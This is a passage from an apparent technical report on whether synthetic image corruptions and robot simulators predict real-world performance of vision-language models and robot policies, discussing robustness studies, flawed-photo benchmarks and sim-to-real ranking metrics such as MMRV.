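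A trend on renders is therefore enough for a first selection, when the candidates are far apart and a mistake would do little harm. It can only decide between close competitors if the gap between results on renders and on photographs is about the same for each model, and a buyer can only check that by photographing some scenes under the relevant conditions. A ranking also doesn't establish whether the best model is good enough. GPT-6 Astra was the best of the 22 models at reading a real tape measure, but it got 56% of the readings wrong.

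## Whether computed corruptions predict natural changes of conditions

The paired chess scenes compare renders with photographs for one model at a time. Other researchers have tested dozens or hundreds of models on both existing photographs with corruptions added by computer and real photographs taken under changed conditions. If the models that handle computed fog well also handle real fog well, testers can use computed fog instead of collecting photographs of real fog. Most of these studies cover image classifiers and other specialised vision models, not VLMs, and their conclusions conflict.

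### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

A model that is better at recognising things in general will usually do better on damaged pictures too. To separate this advantage from robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared each model's score on shifted pictures with the score that its clean accuracy predicts. They call the difference effective robustness:

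ρ = accuracy on shifted pictures − β(accuracy on clean pictures)

The function β gives the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy as the model being tested. If β predicts 60% and the tested model achieves 65%, its effective robustness is +5 points. A model that scores exactly what β predicts has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

Taori and colleagues obtained β by fitting a line to the scores of models not specially trained for robustness. They first converted each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)). On this scale, the step from 90% to 95% is as large as the step from 50% to 68%, and the line can never predict an accuracy above 100%.

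An invented example shows why the correction matters. Suppose ordinary models lose 20 points on corrupted pictures and 10 points under a natural shift, and three models score as follows:

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Natural shift | Effective robustness, corrupted | Effective robustness, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42% | 48% | +2 | −2 |
| B | 70% | 48% | 62% | −2 | +2 |
| C | 80% | 62% | 68% | +2 | −2 |

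Scores under the natural shift correlate at 0.90 with scores on corrupted pictures and at 0.97 with clean scores, so a buyer would have learned more from the clean test alone. The two columns of effective robustness correlate at −1, which means the models that were unusually good at resisting corruption were unusually bad at resisting the natural shift.

A model with high effective robustness isn't necessarily the best choice. Some of the classifiers were trained on pictures altered to fool them. On one set of video frames, their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but their accuracy on the hardest frames averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the same kinds of model without this training.

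### Classifiers on newly collected photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers. The computed changes in their tests included 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. One of the natural changes was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure used to build the original ImageNet test set.

Effective robustness to the corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other (0.24²). Several models resisted corruption much better than their clean accuracy predicted but did little or no better than predicted on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The other natural shifts gave similar results.

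ImageNetV2, however, is an odd comparison for a stress test of blur or distance. Its photographs are not systematically blurrier, darker or taken from farther away than the originals, so there is no obvious reason why resistance to blur should help with them. There was also little variation to predict. Among the more accurate models, the largest gains that Taori and colleagues list for these four collections of new pictures range from 1.1 to 2.1 points, and such small differences make a high correlation hard to achieve.

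Brightness changes and Gaussian blur were better than most other corruptions at predicting which models would do well on newly collected pictures, although no single corruption was a consistent predictor. However, training a model on either one gave it no substantial effective robustness on those pictures.

Clean accuracy was a much better predictor. Among the ordinary models, it explained almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Ranking these classifiers therefore hardly required a corruption test.

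### Real blur and the choice of corruptions

Real blurry photographs are a fairer test of computed blur. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) used a set of them to check whether ImageNet-C, the standard set of computed corruptions, reflects real damage to images. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which reports the same comparison, the set contains 1,000 photographs from Flickr, found by searching for the name of an ImageNet object together with the word "blurry".

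Four changes reduced errors on ImageNet-C: larger models, self-attention, more varied alterations of the training images, and pretraining on additional data. All four also helped on the blurry photographs, but only two helped on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the objects. The computed corruptions in ImageNet-C were therefore a better guide to what helps with real blur than to what helps with a change of style.

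This result supports the use of computed blur but isn't conclusive, because it compares error rates without correcting for accuracy on clean pictures. Larger models and additional training usually improve that accuracy too, so some of the agreement would appear even if neither made a model more robust. The photographs also have no record of the lens or focus distance, so they can't show whether accuracy starts to fall at the same strength of real and computed blur.

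The mix of corruptions also matters. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured how far training on one of 40 corruptions protected a model against another, and used the results to sort the corruptions into six groups. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. Across 21 classifiers, robustness to two corruptions from the same group correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.10 for two from different groups. A benchmark with five kinds of blur and one colour change therefore measures nearly the same thing, resistance to blur, five times.

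The researchers then assembled thousands of random benchmarks from these groups and compared them with five natural test sets. The average correlation with ObjectNet was 0.70 when the six corruptions came from only two groups, and 0.76 when one came from each of the six groups. The correlations with the other four natural sets also rose, by only 0.03 to 0.06.

No selection of corruptions was the best predictor for every natural shift. The set that Laugros and colleagues designed correlated at 0.69 with ImageNet-R, compared with 0.57 and 0.44 for two older benchmarks. On ImageNetV2 the order was reversed, with 0.79 for the new set and 0.86 and 0.92 for the older ones. Choosing the most predictive corruptions therefore requires knowing which natural shift to expect.

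### Street scenes in fog, snow and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reach the most favourable verdict on computed corruptions, in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They tested segmentation models, which assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs taken in ordinary weather in and around Germany. They applied 15 standard corruptions to Cityscapes pictures, at the middle of five strengths, then tested the same models on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night.

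They scored each model by its mean intersection over union. For each class, this divides the area where the model's answer and the correct answer overlap by the total area that either one covers, and then averages over the classes. The scores on computed and real damage correlated as follows:

| Computed corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.76 |
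| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that computed corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions, and that researchers don't need to photograph them. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and image encoder for Cityscapes. Even if the 26 models were independent, a correlation of 0.76 would have a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.89, and models from the same family are not fully independent.

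The larger problem is that the researchers correlated raw scores and describe no correction for clean accuracy. A companion paper from the same group, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), lists among its main findings a strong positive correlation between segmentation models' performance on clean and corrupted images, though its detailed discussion reports only "some correlation". Either way, better models tend to do better on both kinds of picture.

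How much of the 0.76 this explains depends on two numbers that the street-scene study doesn't give. If the scores on corrupted pictures correlate with clean scores at a, and the scores on real bad-weather pictures correlate with clean scores at b, the correlation that remains after removing clean accuracy is

r′ = (r − a · b) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With r = 0.76, r′ is about 0.5 if a and b are both 0.7, and the corruptions would still be useful. If a and b are both 0.85, r′ is only about 0.13, and the corruptions would add almost nothing to the clean test. The researchers have the scores to calculate the actual r′.

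Clean accuracy can't explain every row of the table, though. If it correlated at 0.85 with the scores on both computed and real fog, those two scores would have to correlate with each other at about 0.45 or higher. Their measured correlation was 0.35, so at least one of them must correlate with clean accuracy at less than 0.85.

The choice of corruptions could also favour the conclusion, because four of the 15 (snow, frost, fog and brightness) are changes of weather or light, like the real conditions in ACDC. But only snow predicted its real counterpart well. Computed fog was a poor guide to real fog, and brightness was an even poorer guide to night, which is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. Recalculating the average without these four corruptions would show whether noise, blur and compression can predict the effects of weather without imitating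 it.

### Why the studies disagree

The four results seem to contradict one another, but they answer different questions.

| Study | Natural pictures | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | Correlation of 0.24 |
| Laugros and colleagues | ImageNetV2 | Loss of accuracy | Correlations of 0.69 to 0.92 |
| *The Many Faces of Robustness* | Blurry photographs | Whether a change reduced errors | All four changes helped on both |
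| Agnihotri and colleagues | Fog, rain, snow, night | Raw scores | Correlation of 0.76 |

The first two rows use the same natural pictures, so the pictures can't explain the gap between them. The measure is a likely cause. Laugros and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy from clean to shifted pictures, and they note that this compares models fairly only if their clean accuracy is similar. They report that their models met this condition, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to the far larger ResNeXt-101, so clean accuracy probably still had some influence. The two studies also used different models and corruptions, which may account for part of the gap.

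Results on computed corruptions are more likely to agree with results under real conditions when those conditions resemble the corruptions. Agreement was better for blur and snow than for a new collection of ordinary photographs or a set of paintings. A shared name is not enough, though. Computed fog failed to predict the effect of real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones, and a filter that ignores distance can't reproduce that. A 3D program can, which is a reason to use rendering, but none of these studies tested rendering because they all applied their corruptions to flat pictures.

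### Corruptions in the training data

ImageNet classifiers and Cityscapes models learn from fairly clean, curated photographs, so computed blur is new to them unless their developers add it to the training data. VLMs learn from huge collections of web pictures, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard corruptions are therefore no longer a distribution shift for such models. A good score may reflect practice with blur rather than a general ability to cope with unfamiliar damage.

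The evidence in the LAION-C paper comes from LAION, a public collection of web pictures with captions. Pictures resembling the noise, blur, weather and digital damage in ImageNet-C were easy to find there. Measured in the internal features of an image encoder, the distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C, the paper's own set of six deliberately strange distortions. One of these rebuilds a picture from tiny photographs of similar colours, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

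Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on ImageNet-C and LAION-C, and tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of LAION-C. The vision models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C even at full strength, but fell steeply on LAION-C. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the LAION-C distortions, so they must have some robustness to distortions they were not trained on.

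In another experiment in the study, the researchers trained a large classifier on pictures with the new distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on the mosaics and from 51% to 94% on the vertical lines, and stayed above 99% on clean pictures. A tester who saw only the later scores could easily mistake familiarity with these distortions for general robustness.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the factory's camera may lose focus, the buyer needs a model that can handle blur, however it learned to. But if welding sparks have pitted the lens cover, the model may have seen few such pictures, and a good score on blur is weak evidence of how well it will handle them. The LAION-C distortions are new to the models but unrealistic, since no factory camera turns a picture of brackets into a mosaic of other photographs.

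Models trained on generated pictures offer indirect evidence that training data affects robustness. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained only on the output of image generators were much more vulnerable to common corruptions than models trained on real photographs. This may be because generated pictures contain less accidental blur and noise. But the version of CLIP trained on 371 million generated pictures was also weaker on clean photographs, scoring 55% compared with 68% for a version trained on 400 million real ones, so the difference in robustness may have other causes.

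Web-scale training also makes effective robustness harder to calculate, because the prediction depends on which clean test the researchers choose. ImageNet is a natural choice for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on the web. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) used several clean tests that together covered the training data of every model they compared. This reduced the large effective robustness that earlier studies had found in CLIP-like models. Because the training data of commercial VLMs is mostly secret, outsiders can't be sure which clean tests to include for them.

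Corruption tests may add more information for VLMs than for classifiers if VLMs' robustness is generally as weakly correlated with their accuracy on clean images as it was in the benchmark with 14 corruptions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* also cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur, a difference that clean accuracy might not reveal. It is unclear whether this difference would also appear in real blurry photographs.

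### VLMs on real flawed photographs

Few VLM tests use pictures that were flawed when taken. Even tests with "real-world" in their description often rely on computed damage. *CLEAR* (2026), for instance, introduces MMD-Bench, which uses software to make 48 damaged versions of each picture from six existing benchmarks, covering 16 "real-world corruption types", including lens blur and a dirty lens.

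*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* includes a small comparison of real and computed darkness. It estimates the layer at which a model has largely finished using the picture's tokens. In five VLMs, this point came 2.25 to 2.57 layers earlier for real low-light photographs than the study's predictor had indicated. The researchers had to use a different procedure on these photographs, which might explain the difference, so the result is only a hint that real and computed darkness affect models differently.

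The best evidence on answers comes from photographs taken by blind people, who can't check whether a picture is sharp or the product is fully in the frame. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, selected 1,859 such photographs of groceries, medicines and household goods and had four VLMs describe them. The team checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the product, the brand and the variety. This standard is strict, but the details matter. One person in the team's survey of 86 blind and low-vision people reported that an app had mistaken canned pears for peaches, to which the person's husband was allergic.

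| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
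| All flawed photographs | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Llama and Molmo also ran in a compressed form, which may have made them somewhat less accurate. Even so, the drop in accuracy on flawed photographs is large. GPT-4.1 misidentified 1.5% of the products in good photographs and 25% in flawed ones, although people could describe the flawed ones too.

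The clean scores would have misled anyone choosing between the two open models. Llama and Molmo were less than a point apart on good photographs but eight points apart on flawed ones. Molmo did slightly better than Llama on blurred photographs and far worse on rotated ones. A test that varied only blur would not have shown this weakness, though a separate test of rotation probably would have.

Nearly 60% of the flawed photographs had more than one flaw, whereas stress tests usually vary one setting at a time. The table allows a rough check of whether the effects of individual flaws predict their combined effect. GPT-4.1 kept 79% of its clean accuracy with blur alone, 85% with bad framing and 90% with rotation. If these effects were independent, it would identify about 60% of the products in photographs with all three flaws (98.5% × 0.79 × 0.85 × 0.90). It identified 63.6%. The same calculation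 predicts 26% for Llama, which scored 27.3%, and is four points too low for Molmo and eight too low for Gemini. The calculation fails for GPT-4.1 on photographs with just blur and rotation, predicting 71% when the model scored 57.3%. With 75 photographs, such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The overall figure of 75% does not estimate GPT-4.1's accuracy in daily use, because Garg and colleagues kept a flawed photograph only if at least four of five people had noticed a flaw and most could still describe the picture. This excludes photographs with slight flaws and those too flawed for most people to describe. The good and flawed photographs also show different products, so some of the gap in accuracy between them may come from harder labels.

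Garg and colleagues suspect that the models did badly on blur because their training pictures were sharp. That is hard to reconcile with the many blurred pictures Li and colleagues found in LAION, though neither team examined the training data of these four models. Both teams could be partly right. A blurred web picture with the caption "a can of beans" can teach a model to recognise a can, but not to read "light red kidney beans" in small, blurred print. Beyond a certain point, blur also destroys the letters, and training can't recover them.

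Real blur lowered these four models' scores by 17 to 36 points. VLM-RobustBench can't show whether computed blur would have predicted these losses, because its models and tasks are different. To test this directly, a tester could blur the 729 good photographs with software until the print was as soft as in the 143 blurred ones, ask the same models to identify the products, and compare each model's loss with its loss from real blur.

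## Simulated and physical robot trials

Robot trials are a stronger test of prediction than pairs of pictures. Researchers can run the same control software in a simulator and on a physical arm, then count how often it completes the task in each. Success is usually easy to observe. For example, researchers can see whether a bracket ended up in the red tray.

Most of these experiments use a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers often build such policies on VLMs. For example, π0, from Physical Intelligence, contains the VLM PaliGemma. But a policy's errors affect the images it receives next. The next picture stays the same when a VLM miscounts the brackets in one picture, but if a policy moves the gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the next image shows the gripper in the wrong place, perhaps beside a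 bracket it has just knocked over.

This feedback can make a small visual error worse, but it also gives the policy a chance to recover. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) tested a newer policy, π0.5, on simulated picking tasks. When it succeeded, it had first gripped and released objects an average of 2.65 times. A blurred image that causes one bad grasp may therefore not change the outcome.

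A robot simulator also has to imitate weight, friction and contact, so a wrong prediction may come from the physics rather than the rendering. For both reasons, robot trials are only indirect evidence about a VLM that counts brackets.

Factory engineers might use a simulator to predict which policy is better, how often that policy will succeed, or how much a blurred lens will lower its success rate. These predictions need separate checks, because a simulator can rank two policies correctly but get both success rates wrong.

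### Measuring agreement between simulator and robot

Most studies run several policies both in simulation and on physical robots, then correlate the results. Neither Pearson's correlation nor rank correlation measures how much performance is lost by choosing the wrong policy. Swapping two policies in the ranking hardly matters if they succeed 60% and 59% of the time, but if they succeed 60% and 20% of the time, it could put a policy that fails 80% of the time on a production line.

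The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes this cost into account. For two policies i and j with success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ on the real robot,

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) × Σ maxⱼ V(i, j)

N is the number of policies. The formula takes the worst mistake that involves each policy and averages these over all of them.

Suppose three policies succeed 60%, 55% and 20% of the time on the robot. If the simulator swaps the best two, the policies' worst mistakes are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and their mean, the MMRV, is 0.03. If it ranks the weakest policy first and keeps the other two in order, the worst mistakes are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.40, and the MMRV is 0.38. Simulated success rates of 30%, 25% and 2% would give a perfect MMRV of 0 because the order is right. But the best policy would succeed only half as often in the simulator as on the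 robot.

### Nine tasks on matched hardware

The broadest comparison of simulators is *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026). The researchers set up nine tabletop tasks, including moving, rotating, opening and closing objects, on a physical arm and in three simulators. They tested π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and N1.7.

Four types of change made the tasks harder. Vision changes included blur, contrast and light colour. Language changes reworded the instruction, layout changes moved the objects, and "behaviour" changes introduced objects that were new to the policy. Each policy had 20 simulated and five real attempts per task and type of change, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts. The table shows how well the ranking of the five policies in each simulator matched their ranking on the robot.

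| Simulator | Vision | Language | Layout | New objects | Average rank correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.40 | 0.128 |

REALM predicted the robot results best overall, but not for every type of change. VLA-Arena ranked the models in exactly the right order for reworded instructions, but its ranking for vision changes was unrelated to the real one. It placed π0-FAST second and GR00T N1.7 fourth, while on the robot GR00T N1.7 did best and π0-FAST worst. REALM also ranked the wrong model, π0.5, first for vision changes. Its MMRV of 0.046 for vision implies that choosing π0.5 over GR00T N1.7 would have lowered real performance by at most about 12 percentage points.

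REALM compared only five policies, and a random ranking of five would match the real ranking as well as REALM's did under visual changes about one time in six. The real success rates are also uncertain, because each policy made only 45 attempts per type of change (five at each of nine tasks). At that sample size, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points.

The researchers also checked whether the same changes did the most harm in both settings. For each policy, they placed every type of change on a scale from 0 to 1:

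I = (S_best − S) / (S_best − S_worst)

S is the policy's success rate under that type of change, and S_best and S_worst are its highest and lowest rates across all types of change. The most harmful change therefore scores 1 and the least harmful scores 0. The averages over the five policies were as follows.

| Setting | Vision | Language | Layout | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
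| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not tested |

Only REALM put the types of change in the right order. The order helps in deciding what to fix, but the scale doesn't show how much harm each change does. If a policy on the physical robot succeeds 80% of the time with vision changes and 60% with new objects, but 80% and 20% in the simulator, the scores are 0 and 1 in both settings, although the gap is three times as large in the simulator. The formula also leaves out the undisturbed scene, so vision changes, which scored 0.01, were the least harmful of the four but may still have reduced success. Because REALM pooled blur with contrast and lighting, the score can't isolate the effect of blur.

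To find out what makes a simulator a better guide, the researchers replaced the banana in one REALM task with corn, a zucchini, a hotdog, a carrot and a cucumber. The success rates changed, but the policies' ranking did not. They conclude that the simulator's overall realism matters more than an exact match between objects. That is plausible, but the three simulators differ in physics, appearance and other respects, so the comparison can't show which kind of realism matters.

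The largest reported improvement came from adapting the policies to REALM rather than changing the simulator. After the researchers trained the policies briefly on simulated demonstrations, the average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875 and the MMRV halved to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of performance losses in simulation matched the real robot's worse than with no extra training, perhaps because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator. The researchers needed real trials to find that ten worked best, so a factory can't assume the same number would suit its own robot.

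### Choosing the better policy

Two large comparisons found much higher correlations than these. MolmoSpaces contains more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. Kim and colleagues compared policies' success at picking up objects in these scenes with 752 real picking trials from RoboArena, a project that evaluates policies on robots at different sites. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a neural network instead of a conventional simulator to generate the camera images, and reports corresponding correlations with RoboArena of 0.989 and 0.970 for eight policies.

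The picking trials in MolmoSpaces were not matched scene by scene. RoboArena gives partial credit, whereas the simulated test counts a pick as a success only if the object rises at least a centimetre. The result therefore supports comparing policies over many scenes, but not predicting exact success rates. The correlations were also positive for opening and closing things such as drawers, but they were more uncertain because there were fewer real trials.

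The wording of the instruction also affected the comparison. With phrases common in the policies' training data, π0 came within about one point of π0.5 in simulated picking, but with other phrases it was 14 points behind. Testing only the common phrases would have made the two policies look nearly equal.

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran a more closely matched test with a cheap 3D-printed arm and a virtual copy of it. Five systems, trained without real data from this setup, attempted 45 arrangements, such as placing one object between two others, in both settings. Four were VLA policies. The fifth was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote control code and used one of those policies, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

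| System | Success in simulator | Success on robot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the MMRV is 0, with a 95% interval that reaches 0.169. The match was probably partly luck, since on the robot π0.5 had only one more success than MolmoAct2, and chance could also explain the agent's lead over Galaxea 0.5. But the simulator clearly separated the two strongest systems from the other three.

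A simulator can also help choose between versions of one policy. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a toy-packing policy did best after 5,000 training steps and clearly worse after 7,000, both in the simulator and on the robot.

Simulation predicted real performance much less reliably in *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), which compared nine policies on the simulated and real parts of the RoboDojo benchmark. The rank correlation was between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on the performance measure. InternVLA-A1 had the second-highest success rate on the real robots but tied for second-lowest in the simulator. The gaps were largest in tasks that need precise alignment or complex contact, such as hanging up mugs and inserting tubes.

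Chance may explain part of this failure. Eight of the nine policies succeeded in less than 5% of their real attempts. The published percentages suggest about 170 attempts for most policies, so InternVLA-A1 placed second with eight successes, compared with three for π0. The simulated and real parts of the benchmark also share only six tasks. Despite the low correlation, π0.5 had the highest success rate in both settings, so a buyer using the simulated results to pick the best policy would have chosen correctly.

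A simulator that works for one robot may fail for another. Hickok notes that SIMPLER's developers had shown it could rank real-world policies, but its average rank correlation in the nine-task comparison was only 0.40. A factory that uses a different arm, gripper or set of objects therefore needs some real trials of its own before it relies on a simulated ranking.

### Predicting the success rate

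The evidence that simulators can predict a policy's success rate on a physical robot is much weaker. In Hickok's test, every system did better in the simulator, by an average of 21 points. Subtracting this average from each simulated score would still predict 35% for GR00T N1.7, which achieved 24%, and about 3% for MolmoAct2, which achieved 16%.

Success in the simulator was also a poor guide to individual attempts on the robot. Of the five systems' 126 simulated successes, 57 failed on the robot, while only ten of their 99 simulated failures succeeded there. Simulated failures therefore matched the real result about 90% of the time and simulated successes only 55%, although failures were easier to predict because about two-thirds of all real attempts failed.

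Much of the difference had a physical cause. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily push it away. In the simulator, many of the larger objects were also only 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size. More realistic lighting or lens blur would not have corrected either problem.

Hickok recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper limit on real ones. That fits this experiment, but it isn't a general rule. In *DREAM* (2026), three policies kept their real order on two tasks, and their simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. *SimFoundry* (2026) contains a more extreme case, in which policies had to stack dishes:

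| Policy | Success in simulator | Success on robot |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 64% | 100% |
| π0 | 34% | 100% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0% | 40% |

The MMRV is 0 here too, even though π0.5 had a 30-point advantage over π0 in the simulator that did not appear on the robot. The formula gives no penalty because the two policies had the same real success rate.

*X2Real* (2026) shows how the choice of tasks can hide such errors. The researchers compared one policy's simulated and real success rates across a range of tasks. The correlation was 0.96 for general tasks but fell to 0.74 when they included three tasks that required precision. The policy put glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in the simulator.

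*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even small differences between simulation and reality can make it hard for developers to raise a simulated score in a way that also improves real performance. Real trials are therefore necessary to estimate a success rate, though a factory may be able to combine a few of them with many simulated ones.

### Predicting the harm from blur and camera changes

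The most detailed tests of how visual changes affect robot policies took place entirely in simulation. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of changes to tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated tabletop benchmark. The table shows success rates for five of the ten policies they tested. The fourth column covers what they call "sensor noise", which combines motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur and fog.

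| Policy | No change | Camera moved | Blur and fog | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 51.4% | 68.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 73.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 25.3% | 59.1% |

Policies with almost the same success rate on unchanged tasks differed widely when conditions got worse. UniVLA and π0 were one point apart on unchanged tasks and 54 points apart with blur and fog. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), two newer policies both succeeded in 95% of ordinary attempts but were 7.7 points apart on average under a range of disturbances.

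Fei and colleagues simulate an out-of-focus lens by applying Gaussian blur to the finished image, although the simulator has the distance to every object and could have supported a more realistic effect. Their table also pools defocus with fog and three other kinds of blur, so it doesn't show the effect of defocus alone.

Camera distance is just as hard to isolate. The researchers moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene, or turned it by 2° to 10°, and combined these changes in one score. A policy learns to connect an object's place in the image with a movement of the arm. When the camera moves, the policy may still detect the bracket but reach for the wrong spot. A VLM that only counts brackets doesn't have this problem, so these losses probably overstate how much a more distant camera would reduce its accuracy.

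A camera on the robot's wrist made the policies more robust. Moving the outside camera lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 37 points with a wrist camera and by 79 points without one. Kim and colleagues found a similar dependence on the wrist camera in MolmoSpaces, where π0.5's success rate fell to 2% when they covered it and to 20% when they covered an outside camera. Changing the light's brightness had little effect. However, covering a camera removes its whole view, so this test gives little evidence about how policies handle brackets that partly hide one another.

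Blur and a moved camera together reduced success more than their separate results suggest. In a further test of OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts per condition, the success rate was 57.3% with the camera moved, 71.5% with blur or fog, and 36.7% with both. If each change had reduced success by the same proportion as it did alone, the combined rate would have been about 42%. A factory robot whose camera is both out of place and out of focus could therefore do worse than separate stress tests would predict.

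Much of the weakness came from unfamiliar conditions. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated runs with varied cameras, lighting and noise. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, and from 78.6% to 89.3% with blur and fog. The training and test settings differed, but both used the same simulator and types of change, so part of the gain may not carry over to a real robot.

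Newer policies do better on LIBERO-Plus. Apart from the specially trained policy, the best one in the original comparison succeeded in 69.6% of all altered tasks. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) gives overall scores of 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt. But VLANeXt's developers chose its design by trying many versions and keeping what worked best on LIBERO-Plus, so its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle other disturbances. Large weaknesses remain. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), changing the arm's starting position lowered a new model's success rate on LIBERO-Plus by 36.5 points.

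Fei and colleagues report no trials on physical robots. The nine-task comparison offers a rough check because it also tested π0 and π0-FAST. In LIBERO-Plus, both policies lost less from blur, fog and lighting than from moved objects or reworded instructions, which fits the small relative harm from vision changes on the real arm. But both lost more from rewording than from layout changes, while on the arm layout changes did more harm on average. Neither result is conclusive because the policy versions and tasks differ. The real trials also did not test a moved camera, the visual change that did the most harm in LIBERO-Plus.

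Hickok's work offers some further support for using simulation to predict which conditions are hard. One policy was trained and tested on the real arm, and another in simulation. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, their success rates had a correlation of 0.86. Both did worse with unfamiliar objects, but the comparison did not vary blur or camera distance.

None of these experiments measured how much blur alone lowers success both in simulation and on a physical robot. A tester could compare the two drops as with renders and photographs, but would need many real attempts. With 45 real attempts per condition and success rates near 50%, the measured drop on the robot would have a margin of about ±21 points, too wide to detect a moderate effect reliably. With 200 per condition, the margin would be about ±10 points. A typical attempt by Galaxea 0.5 on Hickok's arm took 38 seconds,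 so the 400 attempts across two conditions would take a little over four hours, plus the time to reset the objects.

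## From a test score to a deployment decision

Before a factory can decide whether its bracket counter is ready, it has to specify the task, the operating conditions, the error rate it can tolerate and the consequences of each kind of error. "Counts brackets accurately" is too vague to test, so the factory might require the model to report the exact number of brackets in at least 99% of open boxes, on the day and night shifts, with the current camera. A general pass mark, such as the 80% in *SynDORBench*, leaves out most of these details.

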